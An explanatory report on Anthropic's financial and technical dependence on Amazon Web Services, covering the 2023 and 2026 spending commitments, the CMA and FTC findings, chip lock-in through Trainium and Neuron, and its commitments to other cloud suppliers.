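In September 2023 Anthropic promised to spend $4 billion on AWS over five years, the same amount Amazon had agreed to invest. The Wall Street Journal reported the commitment that November, and US Federal Trade Commission staff repeated the figure in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). By 2026 the minimum commitment had grown to $110 billion over ten years. Anthropic remained free to use other suppliers throughout, but leaving AWS would have been expensive.

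### The commercial terms of 2023

The CMA described three parts of the partnership as non-exclusive: the supply of computing, access to Claude on Amazon Bedrock, and a licence for Amazon to use Claude in its own services. Anthropic could therefore make similar deals with Amazon's competitors. The CMA's description does not show how much Anthropic had to buy from Amazon.

The computing agreement made AWS the primary cloud provider for "certain workloads", which is more cautious than the wording in Amazon's press release, the majority of workloads. Anthropic told the CMA what percentage of its computing came from AWS in 2023, but the CMA removed the figure from its published decision as commercially confidential. That figure would be the best single measure of Anthropic's dependence on AWS at the time.

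The same non-exclusive agreement covered Anthropic's use of Trainium and Inferentia. This supports Anthropic's account that it was adding Amazon's chips to the ones it already used.

Anthropic is working on future chips with Annapurna Labs, a chip designer that Amazon bought in 2015 for a reported $370 million. Engineers who train large models find out where a chip wastes time, and can ask for changes before the designers finish the next version. Anthropic gets chips that suit Claude better, while Amazon gets advice from a demanding customer and can rent the improved chips to others, including Anthropic's competitors. The CMA did not say whether this work was exclusive.

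Anthropic made a long-term commitment to offer Claude through Amazon Bedrock. The commitment was not exclusive, and Anthropic also sold Claude directly and through Google Cloud.

Reuters reported in August 2024 that the Amazon services due to use Claude included a new version of the Alexa voice assistant. That made Amazon somewhat dependent on Anthropic too, although Amazon was also developing its own models.

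### Why software for one chip is hard to move to another

An AI model consists mostly of numbers, which any suitable chip can store. The code that makes a particular chip calculate with those numbers quickly is harder to move. Developers program Trainium and Inferentia with Amazon's Neuron software and Nvidia's chips with Nvidia's CUDA, and each works only with its own maker's chips.

A developer that moves from Trainium to Nvidia chips must rewrite the code that deals directly with the chip, check that the model's answers are still as good, and adjust the system until it runs fast enough. For a large training run, it must also rework how thousands of chips divide the calculation and exchange results. If the new code uses the chips half as efficiently, the developer needs twice as many of them for the same work.

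Developers who use Nvidia chips can change cloud providers more easily than those who use Trainium, because many providers rent out Nvidia chips. A Trainium user that leaves AWS loses access to Trainium, so it has to change chips too. Changing clouds can be slow even without changing chips. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move its services to Microsoft's cloud, and FTC staff found signs in OpenAI's public code that the move was still under way 17 months later.

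Anthropic already used Google's chips, so its engineers had some experience writing software for more than one kind of chip, which should have made it easier to switch later.

### What the FTC staff found

The FTC can order companies to answer questions and hand over documents even if it doesn't suspect them of breaking the law. In January 2024 it sent such orders to Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI. It asked for their partnership agreements, their reasons for making them, and evidence of each investor's influence over matters such as pricing and product releases. The companies supplied information until September 2024, and FTC staff supplemented this with public information up to January 2025.

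FTC staff saw contracts and internal documents that outsiders hadn't seen, but they had to protect the companies' secrets, so they attributed many findings to "at least one" partnership or to an unnamed cloud company. Such a finding could be about Amazon and Anthropic, Google and Anthropic, or Microsoft and OpenAI.

The staff did name Amazon in their figures on investment and spending, which they took from public sources.

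| Partnership | Investment | Developer's cloud spending commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion, excluding any commitment tied to Amazon's second $4 billion |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |

FTC staff called it "circular spending" when a developer spends much of an investment on the investor's own cloud. At least one of the companies had said publicly that its investment and its cloud contract were separate deals, but internal documents suggested that several of them saw the two as linked. One cloud company listed a large cloud commitment first among its reasons for its partnership.

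The developers also got discounts on computing, some much larger than certain discounts that cloud companies advertise. Google, for example, publicly offered about 56% off some AI machines to customers who committed for three years. The staff did not study what other large customers had negotiated privately, so they couldn't tell whether the developers' prices were unusually good.

At least one partnership had a parity rule, which effectively required the developer to keep its models on the partner's cloud as good and as up to date as the ones it sold directly. The staff did not say which partnership, but if the rule applied to Claude on Bedrock, Anthropic would have found it harder to draw customers away from AWS.

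At least one cloud company also saw its partner's customer numbers and weekly revenue trends, and at least one planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs. The staff did not name Amazon in either case. But they said all three cloud companies have the advantage of running a service like Bedrock, where they can see which models their customers use. Amazon sells its own models on Bedrock alongside Claude, so this information could help it decide where to compete.

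Two FTC commissioners supported publishing the study but objected to its final part, where staff discussed how the partnerships might affect switching costs, access to computing and the use of sensitive information. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, called this part speculation and advised people to skip it or read it "with tremendous skepticism". He argued that a quick study of three partnerships could not support broad conclusions about the industry, or even about those partnerships. Holyoak (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, shared these concerns and noted that some of the analysis relied on public reporting, but thought the study left no doubt that the three cloud companies were shaping the AI market.

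Their objection is a good reason not to treat the staff's warnings as evidence of harm, but it is a weaker reason to doubt the technical facts behind them, since AWS confirms in its own documentation that Neuron works only with Amazon's chips. The objection doesn't affect the findings on circular spending, discounts and parity, which come from an earlier part of the study.

### How circular spending works

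Suppose an investor puts $4 billion into a developer, the developer spends $4 billion on the investor's cloud over five years, and providing this computing costs the investor $2.4 billion. The investor gets its $4 billion back, so it ends up $2.4 billion out of pocket and owns a stake that it bought for $4 billion. It can also report $4 billion of cloud sales, but these are a poor guide to demand because the investor supplied the money. The developer gets five years of computing that it could not otherwise afford, and gives up part of its future value.

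This is a worse deal for the investor when its data centres are full, because it could have sold the same computing to someone else for $4 billion in cash. The stake then costs it the full $4 billion. Amazon was probably closer to this position, at least in 2024. On an earnings call that October, it said nearly every company had more demand for AI than capacity to meet it.

If the developer fails, the investor can lose its stake and a large customer. One unnamed cloud company told the FTC that it saw little risk in building for its partner, because it could rent the machines to others or use them itself. It could do that while demand is strong, but a slump bad enough to ruin a leading AI developer could also leave the machines idle.

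The developer's main risk is overpaying, since it must spend the money with the investor even if another cloud becomes cheaper. If the investor charges 25% more than a competitor, the $4 billion buys computing that would have cost $3.2 billion elsewhere. A large discount at the start makes this less likely, but chips improve quickly, so a price that was good in the first year may no longer be competitive by the fifth.

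Anthropic could not have paid for its 2023 commitment out of sales. The commitment was $4 billion over five years, or $800 million a year if spread evenly. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, gives Anthropic's revenue as $41 million in 2023 and $386 million in 2024, so it had to pay AWS mostly with investors' money, much of it Amazon's.

### From $4 billion to $110 billion

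In November 2024, when Amazon agreed to invest another $4 billion, AWS also became Anthropic's "primary training partner". AWS then built Project Rainier, a cluster of more than 500,000 Trainium2 chips, for Anthropic. By April 2026, Anthropic was using over one million Trainium2 chips to train and run Claude.

That month Anthropic committed more than $100 billion to AWS over ten years, in return for up to five gigawatts of new capacity. Companies measure data centres by the electricity they can draw, and one gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. The agreement covers Trainium2, Trainium3 and Trainium4, and Graviton, Amazon's general-purpose processor. Amazon put the Graviton part at tens of millions of processor cores. It also expected to run more of Claude in Asia and Europe.

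Anthropic gave a firmer figure when it filed to go public. It must spend at least $110 billion on AWS from May 2026 through April 2036, as EconoTimes reported. That averages $11 billion a year, almost 14 times the average under the 2023 commitment.

According to The Next Web's *Amazon puts up to $25 billion more into Anthropic*, the April agreement "locks Anthropic into" Trainium through Trainium4. This describes the financial commitment fairly but overstates the technical restriction. Anthropic may buy later generations of Trainium but doesn't have to, and it has made even larger commitments to Google.

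The spending is also less circular than it was in 2023. Amazon offered to invest up to $25 billion in April 2026 and Anthropic committed to spend more than $100 billion on AWS, so at least three quarters of the money has to come from Anthropic's customers or other investors.

According to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), Anthropic owes the minimum whether or not it uses the capacity. If it moved its work elsewhere, it would have to pay both Amazon and its new supplier. The commitment also binds Amazon to some extent, because Anthropic pays only as Amazon delivers the capacity, so Amazon must build the data centres first.

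### Selling Claude through cloud providers

Amazon also helps bring in Anthropic's revenue. Cloud marketplaces, through which cloud providers resell Claude to their customers, accounted for 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023, 48% in the first half of 2026, and about 44% in the first nine months of 2026. Since Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half and $17.0 billion in the third quarter, the marketplaces' share must have fallen to roughly 40% in that quarter.

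These percentages combine sales through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so they set only an upper limit on Amazon's share. More than 100,000 customers were running Claude on Bedrock by April 2026, so Bedrock is clearly a large part of the total, but Anthropic has not published a separate revenue figure for it.

The percentages also overstate how much of Anthropic's income depends on the marketplaces. *Anthropic, First Read* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) notes that Anthropic records these sales gross, counting the full price the customer pays, including the part the cloud provider keeps. If providers kept a fifth of each sale, for example, the marketplaces' share of what Anthropic receives would be about 39% instead of 44%.

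A business that already uses AWS can add Claude without choosing a new supplier, and this convenience is much of what Amazon offers Anthropic. If Amazon stopped promoting Claude, some customers would buy it from Anthropic or Google, and others would choose a different model on Bedrock. Amazon would lose sales too, so a threat to stop promoting Claude would be costly to carry out.

### Does using other suppliers reduce the dependence?

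By November 2026, AWS was not even the largest of Anthropic's three big cloud commitments.

| Cloud provider | Minimum Anthropic must spend | Share of the three |
|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | 44% |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | 40% |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | 16% |

Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, put Anthropic's computing commitments to all suppliers at $895.4 billion. The AWS minimum is about 12% of that. Bishop (2026), in *Who's getting Anthropic's compute spending?*, found that Anthropic was committing more to Google's chips and to SpaceX than to Amazon or Microsoft.

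The SpaceX contracts have a 90-day notice period, as Cape Fear Advisors noted, so they are a less certain alternative to AWS than their size suggests. The minimums are a poor guide to how much Anthropic uses each supplier today, because much of the promised capacity doesn't exist yet, whereas Anthropic already depends on a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips.

In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term computing, nearly twice the average quarterly minimum it owes AWS. If most of that came from other suppliers, Anthropic can find a lot of capacity outside Amazon at short notice. But the purchase helped turn a $974 million operating profit in the second quarter into a $567 million loss. A sudden break with AWS would be harder still, because Anthropic would have to replace machines it was already using and move the software written for them.

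Anthropic can place new work with other providers more easily than it can move existing work. For example, it can train a new model on Google's chips and leave older models running on Trainium. This gives it some bargaining power whenever it needs more capacity, but Google and Microsoft are imperfect alternatives because they both resell Claude and compete with it.

Anthropic's AWS commitment has become much easier to afford. In 2023, the average yearly commitment was about 20 times Anthropic's annual revenue. The $11 billion a year Anthropic now owes is about a sixth of its annualized third-quarter 2026 revenue.
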